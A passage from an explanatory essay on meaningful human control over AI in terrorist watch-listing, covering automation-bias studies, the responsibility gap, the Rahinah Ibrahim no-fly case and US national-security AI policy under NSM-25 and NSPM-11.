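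Lavender also shows how much Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account differs from Article 36's. The people who approved its use reportedly knew about the errors and accepted them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it serves the commander's reasons and the commander understands it. This control makes the commander culpable but does not justify the attack. Article 36 would deny that Lavender was under meaningful control, because nobody properly considered the individual targets.

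A watch-list agency would be in the same position if it listed everyone above a certain score after finding that nine in ten of a sample were correct. Nobody would then have controlled the decision to list Lenz, though the agency's director might well control the policy.

### Is the concept too vague or too demanding?

Much of the vagueness comes from the word "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons it should follow. A watch-list full of innocent people may track the relevant reason quite well if that reason is to miss as few plotters as possible, but it fails if the reason is that officials should list only people they reasonably suspect. *Humanwashing* also cites three problems, of compliance, dignity and responsibility, that the philosopher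 Linda Eggert raised about control over lethal weapons, and finds all three in civilian fields such as healthcare and finance.

Others worry that hardly any modern system could meet the conditions. Whether one could depends on what kind of understanding tracing requires. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand how a system's behaviour unfolds. If that requires following the calculation, nobody has meaningful control over a large neural network. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only an understanding of the system's capabilities and likely effects. An analyst could know that a model is unreliable for freight agents without knowing how it combines 400 inputs.

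Even this is difficult to achieve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor, Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon, from the likely presence of civilians to the chance that an enemy could take over the software. They add that requiring commanders to understand all this does not ensure that they do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* finds both conditions even harder to meet for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A system can follow its user's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to follow the more distant ones. An analyst who wants to learn whether Lenz is dangerous might tell an agent to find every record that connects him with Beirut. The agent could do so flawlessly and still miss the invoice in Rotterdam that clears him.

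Attempts to make the concept practical have mostly turned the conditions into requirements for designers. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, set out to remove an ambiguity in the existing accounts so that designers could apply them more easily. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls for software that recognises its situation and for results that people can verify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already suggested changing the surroundings as well as the machine. For example, a city can give a driverless car a separate lane if it cannot deal safely with cyclists.

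The equivalent for a watch-list would be a rule that a score may open an inquiry but may never be a ground for a nomination. The model would be just as opaque, but the rule would keep it out of decisions that nobody could check. An agency could also train its reviewers in the model's known weaknesses and require the vendor to make it easy for them to examine what a score is based on.

### Judging a system nobody can see into

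Wood and Rebera think that technical fixes and rules cannot be enough to ensure the responsible use of opaque systems, which also depends on the judgement and character of the people who use them. An experienced operator can get to know a system much as an animal handler gets to know an animal, and learn to notice when the system is near the limit of its abilities. Their default is still not to deploy an opaque system, and they think a commander who does not understand one well enough to set limits on it should not use it.

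Wood and Rebera base the exception on their claim that judgement is a limited resource. A tired or overloaded commander overlooks information and makes bad decisions. They would let her consider an opaque system if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for her tasks and could not recover it in time. She should first try to hand work to subordinates or to software that people can follow. The TSC has more files than its staff can audit, so it could make a similar case for using a model to find duplicate records, which would leave its analysts more time for difficult nominations. The case for letting the model assess those nominations is much weaker, because the agency was trying to save its analysts' judgement for them.

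The comparison with an animal handler also fits watch-lists badly. A handler sees within minutes whether the dog has found anything, but a TSC analyst rarely gets such feedback and could come to trust the model simply because nothing ever contradicted it. Wood and Rebera value expert judgement partly because nobody can reduce it to rules or fully put it into words. That may be a strength on a battlefield, but it is a weakness in a nomination, because even an experienced analyst's feeling that the model is right about Lenz is still a hunch.

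## How often human reviewers correct a machine

No published experiment seems to have tested whether watch-list analysts catch a model's mistakes, but researchers have given similar tasks to army cadets, doctors, passport officers and bank staff. Some participants showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Others showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

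### Following wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

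On the easier images, participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. Wrong AI advice still led members of the public to give up a correct answer in about 18 per cent of cases, and the cadets in about 8 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

Training may explain the cadets' better result, since West Point teaches them about AI and its limits. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults that found over-reliance mainly among people who knew only a little about AI. But the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

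Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1 per cent). How well tested the adviser was said to be made much more difference. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Giving weight to that description is sensible if it is true, but a TSC reviewer would usually have only the vendor's or the agency's word for it.

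Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it.

Medical experts made the same kind of mistake in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A more accurate AI would have improved this balance, but the experts could not reliably tell when its advice was wrong.

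Such experiments may exaggerate the problem when the participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. Watch-list analysts are also experts doing their own jobs, so the 18 per cent figure for the public is probably a poor guide to them.

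### Checking a computer's list of faces

Expertise helps less when the task is hard and the experts get no feedback on their accuracy. When someone applies for an Australian passport, face-recognition software searches existing passport photographs and returns the most similar ones. An officer then decides whether any of them shows the applicant, since a match could mean that the application is fraudulent. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60 per cent of the children's. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students.

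Checking a photograph against a live person is also difficult. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone else. Accuracy varied widely between officers, and some were very accurate, but it was unrelated to length of service or training. Trained officers reviewed the face matches in INTERPOL's Tunis operation, and results like these are a reason to ask how accurate those officers were.

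A wrong label from a machine can make human reviewers less accurate. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces, some labelled as matching or not matching. Without a label, they recognised between 40 and 69 per cent of mismatched pairs, depending on the experiment. They generally did worse with a wrong label than with none. Someone who reviews a false match may therefore be less likely to notice the error than someone who compares the same two faces without seeing the software's result.

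### Rejecting advice for the wrong reasons

A reviewer who often disagrees with a machine is not necessarily correcting it. In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose between job or loan applicants in 12 pairs. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

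Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Participants without an AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men, so the warning did not protect the female applicants.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, including a preference for their own nationality.

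A TSC reviewer could do the same thing. Suppose a model gives two freight agents, Lenz and one from Ohio, the same high score on the same evidence. The reviewer rejects the nomination of the Ohio agent, whose travels seem ordinary, and approves Lenz's. The agency could report that its staff overruled the model in half the cases, even though the reviewer added a bias and corrected nothing in Lenz's file.

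In interviews after the experiment, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, and watch-list analysts seldom learn this either.

### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Adding a person can help a great deal on some tasks. However, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments, found that it would have been more accurate on average to let the better of the two decide alone. The paper measured differences in standard deviations so that tests with different scales could be compared. People with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

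In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, the kind of system that might draft an assessment of Lenz. People and AI together did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone, though the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Their earlier analysis dealt mostly with older kinds of AI, so it is the better guide to a model that only produces a score.

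The averages hide a difference that matters for watch-lists. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results 0.54 worse. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
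| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Participants who could identify birds could catch the AI's mistakes and learn from its correct answers. Those judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

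Nobody can fill in such a table for listing decisions, because agencies do not know which of the people they listed were terrorists. But analysts are probably better than a model at some parts of the job. An analyst can interpret the invoice for Lenz's shipping container, which a model without an input for invoices cannot use. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes child-welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. It also cites failures in policing, medicine and criminal sentencing, so access to a case file does not guarantee a good correction.

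This suggests giving people and software different parts of the work instead of having a person redo the model's whole task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work tended to do better, although the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. At the Terrorist Screening Center, software could check for duplicate records and missing documents while analysts judge whether the facts amount to reasonable suspicion.

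### Rules that require a human reviewer

Governments often respond to concerns about software by requiring a person to review its output. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies in 2022. Some restricted decisions that software makes alone, some stressed that officials were free not to follow its advice, and others required "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that the evidence does not support these policies, because people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also thinks the policies can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. If an agency proposed to list everyone whose score exceeded 0.80, many people would object that the model makes too many mistakes. Adding a reviewer for each case would seem to answer that objection, even if the reviewers approved nearly everyone and the list barely changed.

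Green proposes instead that agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that a model suits the decision and provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public or its representatives could then reject the proposal. The Parliament Magazine's article similarly argues that European law should require tests of human oversight.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to applying Green's demand for evidence to watch-lists, since an agency will not publish its model or its reviewers' results. It could still show them to a congressional committee or to inspectors with security clearances. A defender of human review might also reply that reviewers do more than catch errors, because they can be asked to justify a decision. That is a good reason to keep a reviewer, but it does not make the reviewer more accurate, so Green's demand still applies.

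### How many nominations the TSC rejects

The Terrorist Screening Center handles about 1,200 records a day. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 50 analysts working eight-hour days, and spending an hour on each would take 150. The numbers of nominations the center has accepted and rejected give some idea of what the reviews achieve.

| Year | Additions accepted | Nominations rejected | Rejections as a share of the total |
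|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 181,800 | 3,300 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 79,700 | 7,400 | 8.5% |

The rejected nominations may include requests to change or delete an entry. If so, the TSC turned down an even smaller share of proposed additions than the table suggests. The 2022 figures add up to only about 240 nominations a day. If the TSC was handling 1,200 records a day that year too, most of them were probably changes, deletions or other work on existing entries.

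Rejections more than doubled between the two years while accepted additions fell by more than half. The TSC may have become stricter, or agencies may have sent it worse nominations. Without the reasons for rejection, we also cannot tell how often reviewers questioned the suspicion itself, since a nomination can fail just because it lacks a date of birth.

The TSC could have a low rejection rate even if its reviewers check carefully, because other officials have already reviewed the nominations it receives. Suppose 10 of every 100 draft nominations fall short of the standard. The nominating agency catches six of them, and the NCTC catches three. Of the 91 that reach the TSC, only one should fail, so a perfect reviewer would reject 1.1 per cent. A careless reviewer who rejected one of the 91 at random would have the same rate. The low legal standard also reduces rejections, because a nomination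 can satisfy reasonable suspicion even when the person is innocent.

Other evidence also shows that the reviews are weak. In a Brennan Center report, *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction*, Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez (2023) write that the NCTC largely defers to the nominating agencies and that the TSC seems mainly to confirm that those agencies followed the procedure. They cite a 2007 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general that found errors or inconsistencies in nearly 40 per cent of the records examined. A 2009 report found outdated information in 35 per cent of records. Both findings are old, and a mistake in a record does not make the listing wrong, but they show that many errors got through review.

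Several rounds of review help only if each reviewer looks at the evidence afresh. If three reviewers each independently caught half of the bad nominations, one in eight would get through. If the second and third only checked that the first had done a review, half would get through. A model's score could make the reviews less independent, because all three reviewers might defer to it.

### Why approval is the safer choice

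Officials have much more to fear from missing an attacker than from listing an innocent person. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with explosives in his underwear. His father had warned American officials about him and his name was in TIDE, but nobody had put him on the watch-list, and the failure became a national scandal.

Afterwards, the TSC added people in bulk because of their connections to five countries that the government has not named. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez report that a 2014 review found these additions did not meet the required standard of individual suspicion. The people who kept the list had set aside this standard under pressure, without a recommendation from a model.

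The pressure also exists in ordinary times. According to Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, agencies have formal and informal rewards for making nominations and an interest in emphasising threats that bring them money. A former head of the NCTC office that maintains TIDE described a "zero-tolerance approach" in which the list keeps growing for fear of missing even a slight risk. Just Security notes that, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government prioritises acquiring new information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate.

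Suppose a careful reviewer expects that failing to list an attacker would harm their career 10,000 times as much as listing an innocent person. The reviewer then best protects their career by listing anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above about 1 in 10,000. Flags like those in the earlier mass-screening example, which are right only once in 1,100 times, would be well above that threshold.

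The reviewer could argue that society has the same priorities. A bomb can kill hundreds of people, while a wrong entry on the Selectee List may delay Lenz at airports for a few hours. But the No Fly List can do people much more harm than that, and the harm hardly affects officials because listed people can seldom challenge an entry in public. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez warn that overlisting also weakens security, because too many alerts accustom officers to false alarms and make them less likely to recognise a real threat.

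A score gives the reviewer more reason to approve a nomination. If the reviewer rejects Lenz's nomination and Lenz later attacks someone, investigators will find a record that the software rated him 0.93 and that a named person ignored the rating, whereas probably nobody will ever discover that an approved nominee was harmless.

### Changing the review task

One common proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but does not eliminate it. In both the aircraft and the tissue experiments, the advice changed participants' minds after they had committed to an answer. Deciding first would still leave a useful record. Lenz's reviewer would write down whether the file supported reasonable suspicion, see the score of 0.93, and then have to name the fact that justified any change of mind. If the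 reviewer could name only the score, a supervisor would know that the nomination depended on it.

Hiding the score is not enough if reviewers know that every file they see came from the model. An agency could mix in files that the model did not flag. It could also add test files with a known answer, as airport security managers do when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. One test file might describe an honest freight agent like Lenz and include the invoice, and the reviewer should reject it. Other test files should contain strong evidence that justifies approval, because otherwise reviewers could pass the test by rejecting everything.

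*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a problem in proving automation bias: the correct result is often uncertain or disputed. Test files would also avoid this problem, because the agency would only need to know whether the facts it put in the file meet the standard, not whether a real Lenz is a terrorist. It would need a fair number of files, though, because reviewers who miss one bad nomination in seven still have nearly a 5 per cent chance of catching every one in a test with 20 bad nominations.

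Giving reviewers more time may not stop them from following wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct answer, though it seemed to make their errors larger. The effort of disagreeing may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment where 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If a TSC reviewer can approve a nomination with one click but must write a page to reject it, the agency should expect too many approvals. It could require equally detailed written reasons for either decision.

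Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis but were associated with better human performance in the 2026 one. *Trusting the Tool* offers a likely reason for the difference, citing research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the record of Lenz's payment and the matching invoice would make checking easy, but a statement that payments contributed 0.49 to his score would not.

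An agency can also choose its reviewers by how well they do the task. The large differences among passport officers suggest this could work better than relying on seniority, and *Improving face identification with specialist teams* explores how to select staff to check face-recognition results and how to combine their judgements in teams. Managers would have to keep testing these reviewers, because research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better model may therefore produce fewer bad nominations but make reviewers less likely to notice them.

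## Who answers for a wrong entry

A reviewer who approves a bad nomination rarely hears about it again. For anyone to answer for Lenz's entry, somebody would have to discover the error, ask how it happened, and have the power to act on the reply. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as this kind of relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole agency. For the TSC, the forum might be a court, a congressional committee or an inspector general.

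Suppose Lenz complains and the TSC quietly takes him off the list. He gets what he wanted, but nobody has been accountable to him, because nobody has explained anything.

Blame is different from accountability, because a newspaper can blame an analyst without hearing the analyst's side, and a forum can hear a full explanation and decide that nobody did anything wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to repair the damage. An airline that settles Lenz's claim out of court has met its liability without explaining why its staff called the police. An agency that published its model's code would be transparent but would still not have to answer a question about Lenz.

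People also use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue of good officials from accountability as an arrangement in which a forum can call them to account. An agency full of conscientious people may have the virtue but lack such an arrangement.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. In his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. Someone can be held responsible for an ordinary machine because its manual describes how it will behave. If the machine follows the manual, the operator is responsible; if not, the manufacturer is.

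Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

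In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he addresses the obvious remedy of having an expert check every result. He writes that if there were enough experts to check the machine, nobody would need it. Watch-list agencies do have reviewers, but an agency would buy a model largely because its staff cannot read everything, so the same problem partly applies.

The argument is weaker for a model that an agency trains, freezes and tests before use. Although the agency cannot predict that the model will flag Lenz, it can predict that many innocent travellers will be flagged, about 100,000 a year in the earlier mass-screening example. Whoever puts the model into service has accepted that. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it seems to be the main one for a watch-list.

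Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, takes this view. Kiener (2025) argues that there is instead an abundance of responsibility. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can sensibly ask a responsible person to answer for what they did. People can owe such an answer without being at fault. If a careful owner's dog slips its lead and bites a child, the owner still owes the parents an explanation. By the same reasoning, those who deploy a model have to answer for what it does.

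This reply fits Bovens's definition, since a forum can summon the head of an agency without first proving that the head did anything wrong. Someone is always answerable for the policy, though perhaps no one can explain a particular entry. If a judge asks why Lenz is on the list, the agency's head can explain why the agency bought the model, how it tested it, and why the threshold is 0.80, but none of that explains why Lenz scored 0.93.

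### Many hands

An ordinary nomination already passes through several agencies, and using a model adds at least a supplier and a builder. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for all of it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In Lenz's case, everyone involved could truthfully say they didn't know something important.

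| Who | What they can truthfully claim not to have known | What they can still answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplied the payment records | That anyone would treat a payment to a Beirut shipping firm as a sign of terrorism | Whether the records are accurate and complete |
| The builder of the model | That Lenz exists | How it tested the model, and which groups the model misjudges |
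| The nominating agency | Why the score was so high | Why it relied on the score, and whether it looked for an innocent explanation |
| The TSC | That a model contributed at all, if the nomination did not mention it | Why it accepted the nomination, and whether it asks about models |
| The screening agency | What the suspicion is based on | Whether it stopped the right Viktor Lenz, and how its staff treated him |

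Ignorance is a better excuse for some of those involved than for others. The screening agency does not know the grounds for an entry because the system deliberately withholds them. The TSC could use the nomination form to ask whether any part of the case came from a model. If it never asks, its ignorance is partly its own choice. A forum trying to establish who failed should therefore ask both who knew and who had a duty to know.

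Without such duties, people tend to blame whoever is closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over a system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the system itself.

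On a watch-list, this would happen mostly after attacks, since wrong listings are seldom discovered. An exception is the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, in which a court eventually traced a wrong entry to a form that one man had filled in.

### A form with the wrong boxes ticked

In November 2004, Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form to nominate Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, for several watch-lists. The Ninth Circuit appeals court reproduces the form in its ruling *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019). It had a box for each of six databases, and agents were supposed to tick the ones the person should *not* go into. Kelley instead ticked the ones he wanted her in: the Selectee List, the State Department's visa list, and two lists shared with Canada and Australia. He left the other two boxes blank, which put her on the No Fly List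 and in a border inspection database.

On 2 January 2005, she arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She needed a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Airline staff found her on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. At around the same time, the TSC decided that she did not belong on the list and removed her. She flew the next day with a boarding pass that marked her for extra screening.

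The correction did not help Ibrahim for long, because she was still on the wider watch-list. On 3 January, a State Department official had a stack of visas waiting to be revoked, including hers, based on FBI entries with "virtually no derogatory information". The official did not have time to contact each agent to learn the reason for each investigation. The department decided to treat the opening of an investigation as evidence in itself. It revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January, and in March airline staff in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her board a flight back to the United States.

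Ibrahim asked for a review. About a year later, after she had sued, the TSA replied that it had changed any records that needed correcting, but did not tell her whether hers were among them.

The case took almost eight years to reach trial. The district judge, William Alsup, dismissed her claims against the federal agencies twice, ruling first that only an appeals court could hear them and later that a foreigner who had left the country voluntarily could not bring them. The appeals court revived her challenge to the listing both times. The government then withheld documents as state secrets or sensitive security information. When her lawyers questioned officials under oath, government lawyers objected or told the officials not to answer more than 200 times. Kelley learned that he had filled in the form the wrong way round when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013.

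Meanwhile, officials had kept changing her status. They took her off the watch-list in September 2006 because she did not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard, put her back in March 2007, and removed her again that May. In October 2009 they relisted her under a secret exception to that standard. Two months later, a consular officer refused her a visa and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form to explain why.

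The trial lasted five days in December 2013. Neither side used classified information, yet Alsup had to clear the courtroom at least ten times. Ibrahim could not attend. Another of her daughters, an American citizen who was due to testify, missed her flight to the trial after officials matched her to a watch-list record. The government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security and never had been.

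In January 2014, Alsup ruled that the government had denied Ibrahim due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He compared a wrong entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away", because correcting the main list does not correct the copies in other databases. He ordered the agencies to trace Kelley's error through all of those databases, correct it, and certify under oath that they had done so. He also ordered them to tell Ibrahim that she was no longer on the No Fly List.

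The two sides then disputed her legal fees for nearly seven more years. Her lawyers had asked for $3.9 million, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Alsup awarded them about $455,000. The appeals court overturned that award by eight votes to three, Courthouse News reported, partly because Alsup had cleared the government of bad faith without considering all of its conduct. The government challenged that ruling in *DHS v. Ibrahim* (2019), its petition to the Supreme Court, which refused to hear the case. *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order finally get paid* (2020), an article on the travellers' rights campaign site Papers, Please!, reports that the government settled for an undisclosed sum in December 2020, when Ibrahim still could not enter the United States.

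By Bovens's definition, the system did work in the end, because a forum asked questions, an official explained himself under oath, and the judge imposed a remedy. But the trial explained only the clerical mistake that had put Ibrahim on the No Fly List instead of the Selectee List. Kelley had still meant to nominate her to a watch list, and the Ninth Circuit noted that it did not know how she had first come to the government's attention. The reasons for listing her again in 2009 also stayed secret.

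Kelley also should not bear all the blame. Alsup compared his mistake to a surgeon amputating the wrong finger, and Kelley could have read the instructions. But somebody designed a form on which a tick meant "no", and an agent who ticked nothing would have put the person on every appropriate list. Agencies had no common standard for nominations until 2007. The TSC corrected the entry within weeks of the nomination, but Kelley did not learn what he had done wrong for more than eight years, so nobody would have warned him if he had filled in other forms the same way.

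### If a model had made the mistake

Ibrahim's lawyers could prove the error because the form had survived and Kelley could testify about what he had meant by it. Some software errors would leave similar evidence. If a programmer reversed the labels in the training data, so that the model learned to flag people whom investigators had cleared, an expert with access to both the design documents and the code could see that the code didn't match what the programmer intended. Such an error would also affect far more people than Kelley's did, so somebody would be more likely to notice it.

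A wrong entry is harder to challenge if nobody made a slip. Suppose the model works as its builders intended and gives Ibrahim a score of 0.93 because her travel and contacts resemble those of people already on the list. Her lawyers ask for the basis of her listing and receive only the score. They cannot check it against what someone intended to enter, because no person chose it. They would have to show that she was harmless, and then that the agency should not have trusted the model about someone like her. The agency could reply that it had expected some false positives and that she was one of them.

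The government would probably also resist disclosure more strongly. Alsup could order it to correct Kelley's error without endangering secrets because, as he pointed out, a wrongly completed form reveals nothing of value about how the United States finds terrorists. A model is one of the ways it finds them, so the government would have a much better argument for withholding the model than it had for withholding the form.

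To replace the form, an agency would need to keep a record of the data the model received, the model's exact version, the score, the threshold at the time, and what else the analyst relied on. Kelley's form was almost nine years old when her lawyers questioned him about it. An agency that retrains its model every month and keeps only the latest version could not reproduce a score from nine weeks earlier.

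With those records, an investigator might learn more than came out at the trial. Ibrahim claimed that the government had discriminated against her, and the court never decided whether her religion or origins had played a part. An expert could test a preserved model for discrimination by changing only those details, although the test would not show why an analyst had agreed with the model.

### The 2024 framework

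In October 2024, the Biden administration issued rules that would have required some of this groundwork. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), covered AI used in national security systems, which include the government's classified and intelligence systems. Agencies had to presume that AI was "high impact" if it controlled or significantly influenced whether someone was classified as a known or suspected terrorist, and if that classification could affect the person's liberty, immigration status or ability to enter the country. A model that proposed Lenz for the Terrorist Watchlist would closely fit this description.

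Agencies had 180 days to begin following a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- They had to assess the risks in writing and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, they were not to use it.
- They had to test the system in realistic conditions, and look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.
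- They had to train operators in the system's limitations and take steps against automation bias.
- They had to establish "clear human accountability" for decisions based on AI.

The framework also dealt with the problem of many hands. Agencies had to identify who assessed each kind of risk and set up ways to hold developers, operators and users accountable for their own contributions. The framework banned intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a warning that they were. A TSC reviewer who received a report about Lenz with that warning would at least have known what to ask. Departments also had to consider what to do with models trained on information that later turned out to be wrong, which would have included any model trained on Ibrahim's entry.

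An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these minimum practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if a practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The framework created no rights that anyone could enforce in court. If AI contributed to an employee losing access to classified information, the agency generally had to tell the employee and, where practicable, offer a way to dispute the decision. But it had no such duty to someone whom AI had helped to classify as a terrorist.

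### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The new memorandum also rescinds "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, since the framework existed to carry out NSM-25. It does not list high-impact uses or mention the classification of suspected terrorists. It requires that AI use respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law, and it makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for this.

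The details were to follow within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, in a governance policy and a classified annex. The memorandum assigned the policy to the government's budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee usually handles computer security, judging by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which sets out its structure. No public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early December. Agencies have to update their rules only after the new guidance arrives, so some rules written under the framework may still apply.

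The administration argues that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals pressed ahead with little regard for civil liberties. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability and systems that officials can control. NSPM-11 also orders new testing methods and staff training. A defender could add that when many people contribute to an entry, a simple rule that the agency head answers for everything works better than a checklist that divides the work among boards and officers, who can then blame one another.

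EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, criticises the memorandum in its statement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. The group says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while providing little information on how agencies should protect them.

On the published text, the critics have the stronger case. NSPM-11 names the actors but no forum to question them, so it comes closer to treating accountability as a virtue than as an arrangement. The framework did not provide strong outside forums either, but it required agencies to produce documents that an inspector could ask for, such as a risk assessment and test results. An official who had skipped them would have had to explain why. Under NSPM-11 alone, the head of an agency could sincerely accept responsibility for Lenz's entry and have no such documents to show.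 The unpublished policy may fill this gap, and NSPM-11 directs the policy's writers to stay close to the rules for civilian AI "to the extent appropriate".

NSPM-11 also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That test makes sense for a drone, but an agency that never finds out it has listed harmless people would struggle to pass it. Like the framework, NSPM-11 gives Lenz no right to sue the agency if it fails this test.

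### Who is able to ask

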